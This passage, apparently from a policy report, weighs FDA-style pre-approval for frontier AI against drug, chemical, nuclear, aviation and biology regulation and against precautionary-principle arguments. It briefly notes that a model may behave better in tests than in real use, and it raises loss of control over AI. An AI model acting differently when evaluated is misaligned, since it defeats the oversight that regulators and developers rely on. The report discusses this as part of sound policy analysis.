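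The 1962 amendments began with Senate hearings about drug companies that sold dubious products at high prices. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have passed the amendments without thalidomide, a tranquilliser sold in Europe that caused deaths and severe birth defects. The FDA kept it off the American market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, which the law regulated only lightly.

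Thalidomide is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on manufacturers. The FDA kept the drug off the market while its safety was in question, without having to prove that it harmed unborn children. During that time, evidence of the harm arrived from Europe. Under the 1906 law, Americans could have bought the drug until somebody discovered the harm.

The thalidomide case is weaker support for the 1962 amendments. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide when the harm came to light, and might well have approved it later. It quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug out, because of the limits of animal testing. The requirement to prove effectiveness also played no part in keeping thalidomide off the US market.

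Thalidomide is therefore evidence that delay helps when the harm is already appearing elsewhere, as it was among European families, but not that approval regulators can recognise an unfamiliar danger. When a company releases an AI model worldwide on one day, no country can wait to see its effects in another.

### What the 1962 amendments cost

The economist Sam Peltzman studied whether consumers gained from the 1962 amendments. The number of entirely new drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To test whether the law caused the decline, he built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already available. The model fitted the years 1948–62 well, including a steep fall just before the amendments passed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the period afterwards, so he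 attributed the whole decline to the law. A comparison with Britain was consistent with this, as the United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for each British one in 1960–61 but only 0.52 in 1966–71.

Peltzman found little sign that the drugs missing after the 1962 law would have been useless. Before the law, hospitals, whose buying committees had expert advice, were slower than the ordinary market to buy new drugs. New drugs made up 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories after one year, against 14% elsewhere. After four years, however, the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% elsewhere. Hospitals would have kept avoiding the new drugs if the experts had found them worthless. Peltzman also used the American Medical Association's drug evaluations to estimate how much money patients wasted on poor new drugs. The waste fell from $17.3 million a year to $3.4 million after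 the law, but the benefits of new drugs fell too, and the wasted share stayed at about a third. He concluded that the law had worked much like an arbitrary quota on new drugs, and that it cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, critics challenged Peltzman to show how many of the missing drugs would have been ineffective. His own figures leave some room for doubt. Of the drugs the medical association evaluated, 16 of the 80 introduced in 1960–62 looked ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of the 94 introduced in 1964–70. The proportion of doubtful drugs fell by about half, although Peltzman judged this evidence too weak to rely on. His model also used only 15 years of data.

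A more important limit, for a debate about catastrophic harm, is that the article doesn't count the injuries that stricter trials may have prevented. It only weighs the value of lost medicines against money spent on useless ones, so it cannot show whether the rules were worth having as protection against another thalidomide.

### Patients who waited

Critics of the FDA call the delay in getting useful medicines to patients the "drug lag". Their favourite example is beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 article, states that the FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. It cites estimates that the delays to this and related drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. Covid-19 vaccines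 were approved unusually fast, but the economist Casey Mulligan estimates that even a half-year delay cost about a trillion dollars in the United States, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

The number of deaths from a delay is hard to establish, because it depends on how many patients would have taken the drug and how many of them it would have saved. The beta-blocker estimates also count only the harm from delay, while a full account of the FDA's caution would subtract the people whom delay protected from harmful drugs. Still, the critics are right that the victims of a false alarm are hard to identify. The article argues that this makes officials too cautious, since the public blames them for a drug that injures people but not for one that arrives late.

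One response is to vary the standard of proof with the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict drug trials should be to minimize overall harm to patients. They concluded that the usual limit on false positives is too strict for the deadliest diseases that lack good treatments, and too lax for some less deadly ones.

Suppose, for example, that 400 drugs are awaiting trial and 200 of them work. Under a strict standard of evidence, regulators approve 5 of the useless drugs and reject 40 of the good ones. Under a lenient standard, with trials of the same size, they approve 40 useless drugs and reject 5 good ones. The lenient standard is better if rejecting a good drug does more harm than approving a useless one. That is probably true for a cancer that kills most patients within a year, and probably false for a mild rash that existing creams treat. This example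 applies the previous section's decision threshold to medicine.

The same reasoning is an argument against holding every AI system to a single standard of proof. However, applying it requires figures that drug regulators can estimate from long experience with similar products, and an AI regulator would lack that experience.

### Why AI is harder to approve than a drug

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell ask what approval regulation needs to work, without taking a position on whether it is the best system even for drugs. In their account, its strength comes from combining compulsory tests with a veto. A company that expects a demanding regulator runs tests it would otherwise skip. It also has reason to behave well, because its future profits depend on the regulator's view of its next product. AI developers release new models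 often, so the second incentive could be strong for them too.

A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but an AI model can change. Its developer or a customer can train it further (fine-tuning) or connect it to software that lets it carry out longer tasks, and either may give it dangerous abilities that it lacked during testing. If every change needs approval, the regulator will receive more applications than it can handle, but if none does, approval will soon mean little. Carpenter and Ezell add that the companies deploying a model may not have built it and may lack the information to test it properly. Evidence about AI systems is also harder to pool, because an accident with one version of a model may reveal little about another, whereas thousands of patients taking one drug provide data about the same thing.

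The harms of AI are also much less familiar than those of drugs. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so regulators know how to measure it, how often it happens and what it leads to. With AI, experts may be able to list the possible disasters but not estimate their probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may not even be able to list them all. Testers can attack a model to see what goes wrong, but they mostly look for failures they have already imagined. Similarly, officials ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis without considering a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine the end of the world is not enough to justify the most restrictive rule.

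Most drugs harm only the people who take them, but an AI system can also harm people who never used it, including people in other countries. The FDA can approve a dangerous medicine for people who are sick enough to need it, but that justification fails when other people bear the risk, as does Bostrom's surgery comparison. A single national regulator can also do less about harm that crosses borders, because developers may move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicine.

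AI may be dangerous before anyone sells it. Thieves can copy and use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug left on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, for some later changes to a model, or even for operating a large data centre. Drug law offers a partial precedent, since companies need permission to start human trials, long before they can sell a drug. But companies can test a drug on animals before they get that permission, and there is no equally good substitute for testing a model that doesn't exist yet.

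A regulator must also be able to see what companies are doing. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, patients and outside scientists, while an AI developer can test a model in private. Banks are private companies too, and American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners to monitor them in 2022. Large training runs are easier to notice than small ones because they use so much computing power that the companies supplying it may be able to detect them.

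Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but that governments and researchers might create them. The FDA's powers took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics. International competition did not weaken its standards. European countries once had looser drug rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American system. Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning from experience may fail if the most severe harm comes early and is hard to escape.

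These difficulties are a stronger argument against copying the FDA's procedures than against making developers prove safety, since critics would face them too if they had to prove danger. But they do add to the drawbacks of putting the burden on developers. If no accepted test can show that a model is safe, a drug-style rule could block good and bad models alike, much as Peltzman thought the 1962 amendments blocked good and bad drugs.

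### What an AI regulator could borrow

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was more optimistic. Its paper *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and concentrates on the FDA's oversight of high-risk medical devices, including software. The paper is about foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that other companies build into their own products. The institute considers these models at least as complex as the riskiest medical devices and potentially just as dangerous.

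It identifies several features of the FDA's approach that reduce risk. Riskier and more novel products face more tests. The agency stays in contact with developers from early development onwards and has legal powers to obtain their data. Developers carry the burden of proof at a series of approval gates. The institute proposes that a regulator approve each foundation model before it goes on the market, with independent audits as part of the process. Existing agencies would separately approve the model's use in areas such as medicine, according to the risk.

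This arrangement deals with part of the problem of defining the product. A regulator could judge a model's general abilities once, and leave a hospital system built on it to medical regulators. Developers would also have to describe the changes they expect others to make. To reduce the secrecy, the institute wants regulators to require advance notice of large training runs and to have strong powers to investigate. It recommends funding at least comparable to that of other safety regulators, such as Britain's aviation authority (about £140 million and more than 1,000 staff) and its nuclear regulator (about £90 million and 700 staff).

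The proposals are weaker against danger before release. A developer would have to give notice of a large training run, but would need the institute's approval only when the model is about to go on the market. For harms that nobody foresees, the institute would rely on new assessment methods and closer monitoring after release, and could make a company suspend a model. Like learning from real use, which Gans argues for, monitoring works only for harms that society can notice and correct in time.

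The institute also sees drawbacks in the FDA's approach. Compliance is expensive, which may favour large companies, and the institute suggests lighter requirements for smaller ones with fewer users. The FDA mostly assesses products for narrow uses, so its methods may miss the unexpected abilities of a general-purpose model. A regulator that depends on industry for expertise may also come to serve the industry's interests.

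### "Just like an FDA drug"

In May 2026 the White House briefly considered treating some AI models like drugs. Officials were worried that new models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help attackers break into computer networks. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order. He said that future models that might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). Taken literally, this would have put the burden of proof on developers.

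Opponents replied that approval would take too long. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that a typical drug needs 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. Delaying a model could also hold back work across the economy, including the search for new medicines. The comparison overstates the time a regulator would add, because most of a drug's 10 to 15 years goes into research and trials, not the FDA's review. But even the usual ten-month review would take up most of a model's life. An approval system for AI would have to decide within weeks or start reviewing a model during training.

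The article also argues that large companies can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers cannot. The Ada Lovelace Institute had the same concern. The objection is strong if the rule covers AI in general, but weaker if approval applies only to the few most capable models, since training one costs more than most start-ups and universities can pay. A small developer that modifies someone else's powerful model would still face this burden if the modification needed its own approval.

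The third objection is constitutional. Because AI models produce text and images, the article argues that requiring permission to release one resembles a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Drug approval doesn't raise this problem because drugs aren't speech. The strength of the objection may depend on what the regulator examines. A rule about whether a model can hack into a power station would probably be easier to defend than one about the opinions it expresses. The article accepts voluntary testing and early access for people who defend computer networks.

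Hassett's idea met resistance inside the White House as well. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, played down his remarks. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, argued that the real danger was Chinese and other foreign models, which would soon have advanced hacking abilities, and that the United States should respond by strengthening American computer systems. By 21 May the draft order was voluntary. It offered the government 90 days of access to the most capable models before launch, and a clause said it could not be read as permitting compulsory licensing. Trump still postponed the signing that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker".

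The draft also differed from drug approval in that the National Security Agency would have tested models in secret. The FDA is a civilian agency that publishes its evaluations, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Secret tests might uncover dangers that a public agency would miss, but they give outsiders no evidence they can examine. Neither the draft nor the voluntary order that Trump signed on 2 June required developers to prove anything before release. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported that Sacks was keen to distinguish the order from an "FDA for AI".

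## How have other precautionary regimes worked?

Governments have had to decide who must prove what for industrial chemicals, nuclear reactors, aircraft and risky biological research, as well as for drugs. They have made different choices in these fields, often citing the precautionary principle. The principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before scientists have established the harm, and these rules differ widely on the burden of proof.

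### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle at a 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. But this leaves the burden of proof open. A government could accept Principle 15 and still make critics show that a danger is at least 20% likely before it restricts anything.

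The strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precaution whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" and says the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". It does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the precaution to be cost-effective. The statement sets no standard of proof, although in their summary the organisers expect proponents to vouch for an activity's "harmlessness", which hardly anyone could do if that meant being certain of it.

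The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out conditions for using the principle. Officials must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. If the risk remains uncertain, any measure should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with measures taken in similar cases. Officials should examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, and review the measure as the science develops. The measure may also assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Commission rejected zero risk as a goal and accepted that doing nothing is sometimes the right response.

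The Commission was willing to reverse the burden of proof case by case, but not as a general rule. Legislators had already reversed it for products they presumed hazardous, such as drugs, pesticides and food additives. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that for most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger. Official European precaution is therefore much closer to the Rio Declaration than to the Wingspread Statement.

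The Commission also said that a precautionary measure should last as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. A pause fixed at six months, by contrast, would end whether or not anyone had learned more about the risk.

### Seven regimes compared

In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) found that neither was more precautionary across the board, and that which one was more precautionary depended on the risk. The rules below differ as much within the United States as between the United States and Europe.

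| Regime | Who must prove what | Stage | Judge | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU chemicals law, since 2007 | Companies supply safety data, but authorities must show unacceptable risk to restrict most chemicals | Before sale for data, usually after it for restrictions | European Chemicals Agency and European Commission | Many companies filed incomplete data |
| US chemicals law, 1976–2016 | The government had to show unreasonable risk | Mostly after sale began | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then the courts | The EPA could not ban most uses of asbestos |
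| US chemicals law, since 2016 | The EPA must reach a finding on every new chemical, and must still show unreasonable risk to restrict an old one | Before manufacture for new chemicals, during use for old ones | EPA, then the courts | Reviews ran late |
| US nuclear licensing | The operator shows adequate protection of the public | Before construction and before operation | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and very high costs |
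| US aircraft certification | The manufacturer shows that a design meets safety standards | Before passenger service | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), partly through the manufacturer's own staff | Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Nobody during the pause; afterwards, researchers show adequate containment | Before an experiment | Other scientists, then the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Few outsiders took part, and weapons were off the agenda |
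| US gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | Nobody during the pause, apart from exemptions; afterwards, researchers show that benefits justify risks | Before federal funding | NIH and the health department | Disputed scope, and no control over private work |

### Chemicals and the cost of ignorance

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it let about 62,000 chemicals stay on the market without new tests. Before the EPA could order a company to test one of them, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. The agency therefore often needed evidence of danger before it could order the tests meant to find it. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical but did not have to test it, and most notices contained no health data. If the EPA did not act within the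 90 days, the company could go ahead. In three decades the agency required tests on about 200 of the old chemicals and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

The EPA spent ten years building its case against asbestos and in 1989 banned almost all uses. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. Nobody seriously doubted that asbestos causes cancer. The agency lost largely because the law also required it to choose the least burdensome remedy that would work, and the judges found that it had not properly weighed milder ones. A government could likewise prove that frontier AI is dangerous and still lose in court if the law required it to show that every measure short of a halt would be inadequate.

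Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016 and let the EPA order tests without first finding a risk. The agency must now reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone manufactures it, and if it has too little information, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until it knows more. This reversed the default for new chemicals, but for existing ones the EPA still has to show unreasonable risk, though it must now evaluate them on a schedule. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the country. But the EPA has missed many of its deadlines, and new chemicals often wait far longer than the 90-day review period. Because manufacturers must wait for a decision, a shortage of reviewers delays safe chemicals as well as dangerous ones.

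The European Union had reformed its own law earlier, under the slogan "no data, no market". Since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year has had to register it and supply safety data, with more tests for larger amounts. The rule also covered chemicals already on the market, in stages that ended in 2018. The European Chemicals Agency checks that each file is complete but examines only some in depth, so registration does not amount to approval. Authorities who want to restrict a chemical must normally show that its risk is unacceptable. Companies need permission only for listed substances of very high concern. To get it, they must show either that they control the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists.

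For most chemicals, European law makes companies produce the evidence but leaves authorities with the risk of losing if the case is unclear, much as the education law in *Schaffer* did with schools and parents. Authorities therefore don't need evidence before they can demand it from companies. The system works less well when companies submit poor evidence. Official checks found that many files lacked required information, and companies could usually keep selling while regulators sought it.

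### Reactors and aircraft

An American nuclear operator must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that there is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for the public, a standard well short of certainty. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that a 1975 government study, the Rasmussen report, put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor operates, a hundredfold range. Regulators could still license reactors despite this uncertainty because engineers understood how a meltdown would happen and could build several independent barriers against it. Frontier AI has no comparably tested set of barriers.

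Nuclear construction in the United States was already declining before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, although critics often blame its collapse on excessive caution after the accident. Hansen and Tickner report that by September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, fuel costs had drained the utilities' finances, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. This is good evidence that fear after the accident was not the main cause. Regulation may still have contributed, because changing safety requirements can also raise the cost of building a reactor.

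Japanese nuclear regulation shows how a licensing system can fail after it has granted a licence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The plant's operator had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could strike the site, far above the height the plant was designed to withstand. It commissioned further study and left the plant running. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Although the operator was formally required to keep the plant safe, uncertainty about the tsunami counted in favour of continuing to run it.

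Aircraft makers face a stricter numerical standard. In a large airliner, any failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers conventionally take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so manufacturers combine failure rates for individual parts with an analysis of how the parts interact, and they draw on decades of accident investigations. Software faults do not follow such failure rates, so manufacturers must document every stage of software development for regulators to audit. Kierans and colleagues argue that such requirements have helped innovation in aviation by reducing uncertainty about liability.

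The same system approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing had added software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and it assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software.

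A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA announced on 12 March that it had "no basis" to do the same, but grounded the aircraft a day later, when new evidence linked the two crashes. While the cause was uncertain, China stopped the flights until someone could show that they were safe, and the FAA let them continue until it had evidence of a common fault. The FAA then made Boeing demonstrate the repair, which took 20 months. An approval rule for AI would need to specify in advance what kind of incident suspends an approval, because a regulator that has approved a product has some reason to defend its decision.

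### When biologists paused

The best-known voluntary pause in science concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses. They had no evidence that such an experiment had harmed anyone, but they wanted time to assess the hazards. Scientists appear to have complied.

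In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the NIH turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared organisms did not appear.

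The pause lasted seven months. It delayed research more than it prevented it and gave scientists time to devise containment, so it is a good example of the value of waiting to learn. It also had unusual advantages, because few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and no large industry yet relied on the results. But nobody monitored compliance. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was then starting a secret weapons programme that would use the new methods.

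The most controversial gain-of-function research makes a virus more contagious or more deadly in order to study how it might evolve. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later allowed ten to continue.

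The government also commissioned a long study of risks and benefits. Records of laboratory accidents were too poor for reliable estimates of absolute risk, so the study mainly compared one kind of experiment with another. In December 2017, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, officials replaced the pause with a required review of whether each project's benefits justified its risks and whether researchers could answer the same question more safely.

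The government could enforce this pause by withholding its own money, but that gave it no power over private laboratories. The pause's scope was also disputed, because officials had to judge in advance whether an experiment was likely to make a virus more dangerous. Scientists still argue over whether officials should have stopped coronavirus work in Wuhan that the NIH was partly funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause while officials wrote a stricter policy. A rule that covers only "dangerous" AI training would raise similar disputes, because officials would have to judge the danger before the training took place.

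### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency collected many histories of delayed action in two volumes called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that, for each case in the first volume, the editors asked when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators then did or failed to do. Asbestos is again the clearest example. A British factory inspector reported the harm from its dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type in general use until 1999.

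These histories show that regulators can miss real dangers for decades despite good warnings, but not how often precaution is mistaken, because every case in the 2001 volume was a missed danger. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms but received no suitable examples. For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who had taken part in the Wingspread conference, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find some. They compiled 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm and concluded that only four of them were false alarms.

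| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Action would have exchanged one risk for another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on using radiation to sterilise food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner infer that fear of false alarms is misplaced, and that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers.

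The count of false alarms itself depends on a burden of proof. A case counted as a false alarm only if there was "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. Of the 32 cases in which the risk was judged either real or absent, four were false alarms, or about 13%. Another 32 cases were undecided. If all of those risks proved real, the share would be four out of 64, or 6%. If they all proved imaginary and regulators had acted on each of them, it would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. The evidence in the chapter doesn't show where the true share lies within that range.

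In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also disputes the cases that Hansen and his co-authors classified as real risks in an earlier version of the study. He argues that they sometimes treated cautious regulatory assumptions as facts and ambiguous statistical associations as causes, so a non-existent risk could meet their criteria for a "real" one. Hansen and Tickner admit that some of the classification is subjective, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

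A study that started from a different list found a much higher share of false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher had selected them because they were controversies, and had not limited the list to alarms that critics had dismissed. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) false. His figure is higher partly because he counted alarms whether or not a government acted on them. The two studies also classify individual cases differently. For example, the review of Mazur's book counts a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as false, while Hansen and Tickner's list counts it as undecided.

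Hansen and Tickner's sample can be used to measure how often critics of regulation were right about the particular cases they complained about, at least by a demanding test. Measuring how often precaution itself is wrong would require a random sample of precautionary decisions. Even that would miss products that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal, as some may have done after the 1962 drug amendments. It could also miss products that regulators kept off the market so effectively that nobody found out whether they were safe. The restrictions on recombinant DNA are not among the 88 cases, although a critic could reasonably have proposed including them.

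The four confirmed false alarms also provide little evidence about halting a technology. Only the food case involved holding one back. The maize and swine flu decisions both led people to do more of something in case a threat returned. In the food case, the authorities granted no new approvals from the late 1960s until the early 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with Hansen and Tickner's suggestion that regulators can quickly correct a false alarm.

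### Sunstein's objection

The swine flu programme illustrates the main philosophical objection to precaution, which is that acting and not acting can both be dangerous. In early 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal, and the disorder was several times more common among vaccinated people. Refusing to vaccinate would also have been a gamble, because the virus might have killed millions if it had behaved like the 1918 strain.

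In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argues that this conflict is typical. If anything that might cause harm needs proof of safety, then so do regulation and inaction, because both can cause harm. The strong principle therefore forbids every available option. Sunstein objects that it leads to no decisions, rather than to bad ones. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, often new or vivid ones, and overlook the risks of avoiding them.

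Applied to AI, the objection is that a halt might cause deaths by delaying medical research, or help a less careful country take the lead. Someone who demands proof that AI is safe, but not that a halt is safe, has already decided which dangers to count. The objection has less force against the weak version of the principle, which requires nothing and so cannot impose contradictory requirements. A law can also avoid contradiction by stating which activities it covers and what happens by default, as aircraft rules do. But lawmakers still need a reason for choosing that default, and the precautionary principle alone does not provide one.

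Officials in 1976 also had a middle option. One member of the government's vaccine committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee barely discussed the idea, and officials who considered it feared that distribution would take too long. In hindsight, storing the vaccine would have avoided most of the harm. Sunstein's paradox is less troubling when such an option is available, because one option may have a much milder worst case than the others.

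### Gardiner's conditions and frontier AI

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes, but only under conditions adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and be rejecting options that have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

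Frontier AI meets the condition about probabilities fairly well, since nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of catastrophe. But a principle that applies only when probabilities are missing would stop applying once experts agreed on a figure, however high. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) avoids this problem by basing precaution on giving extra weight to worse outcomes, even when their probabilities are known. It finds this a better foundation than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

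The condition that people care little about the possible gains is harder to meet. A healthy person might be willing to wait ten years for better medicine, but a patient with a fatal illness may die before it arrives, and Bostrom's argument about the victims of delay rests on such patients. The condition therefore fits a short halt much better than a permanent ban, because the halt postpones most of the benefits and prevents fewer of them.

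Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would be unacceptable. Whether a halt would guarantee anything better depends on who takes part. If one company stops and a reckless rival builds the same system, the worst outcome is still possible, so maximin gives that company no reason to stop. A halt that binds all the leading developers would do much more to rule out the worst case. But if governments had to enforce it by threatening war, the halt's worst outcome might be almost as bad.

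People disagree most about whether the feared outcomes are realistic. Gardiner's rule requires a credible account of how the harm would happen, but gives no test for what counts as credible. Current AI comes closest to meeting his conditions when the proposed halt is temporary, covers all the leading developers, and applies to systems for which there is specific evidence of a route to catastrophe. His conditions give little support to stopping AI in general, or to a single company stopping alone.

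Some philosophers doubt that any single rule can capture what caution requires. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a few practices from navigation match our intuitions about caution better than his principle does. A ship's captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and keep away from rocks, without calculating which course has the least bad worst outcome.

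### Steel's test of proportionality

Daniel Steel's 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* keeps a general principle but makes it adjustable. Each version specifies how much evidence of harm is enough, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be proportional, which Steel divides into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version used to justify it does not also count against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

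This is a direct reply to Sunstein. Suppose the rule is to avoid any action that could lead to catastrophe by a scientifically credible route. If training a very powerful AI system could do so, the rule supports a halt, unless the halt itself has an equally credible route to catastrophe. Slower medical progress would be a grave loss but would not normally count as a catastrophe in this sense, whereas a nuclear war started to enforce the halt would. The rule could therefore support a negotiated halt but reject one imposed by military force.

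The test works only if both sides face the same standard of evidence. Advocates of a halt can't rely on a merely conceivable AI disaster and then demand strong evidence that a halt would lead to war or to a dangerous rival's victory. Opponents can't treat a rival's victory as certain while dismissing loss of control as science fiction. If a merely conceivable disaster is enough evidence for either side, Sunstein's paradox returns, because almost any policy could conceivably end in disaster.

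Steel's efficiency test favours measures narrower than a general ban, provided they work. If licensing the few most capable models would prevent the same catastrophe as stopping all AI research, licensing passes the test and the ban does not. The asbestos ruling depended on a similar comparison. The test helps lawmakers compare remedies, but they still have to decide which side loses if nobody can show that the milder remedy is enough.

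## Why might clear proof of danger come too late?

Requiring critics to prove danger protects people only if the proof comes while there is still time to act. Britain's final ban on asbestos came about a century after an inspector warned of the danger, but asbestos harms people gradually, so even a late ban was worth having. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, a later ban would achieve nothing.

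### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, society can easily change it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

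A technology becomes harder to control as people come to depend on it and companies invest in it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. He found that mistakes were hardest to correct in technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. Frontier AI increasingly resembles these technologies. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, developers had announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that companies keep deploying AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a problem only after serious harm.

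Collingridge thought the dilemma was manageable. Genus and Stirling complain that the many writers who cite it seldom engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, proceed in small steps, and prefer projects whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to undo. They can do this without forecasting the harm. His advice is a further reason to prefer AI models that their developers can withdraw.

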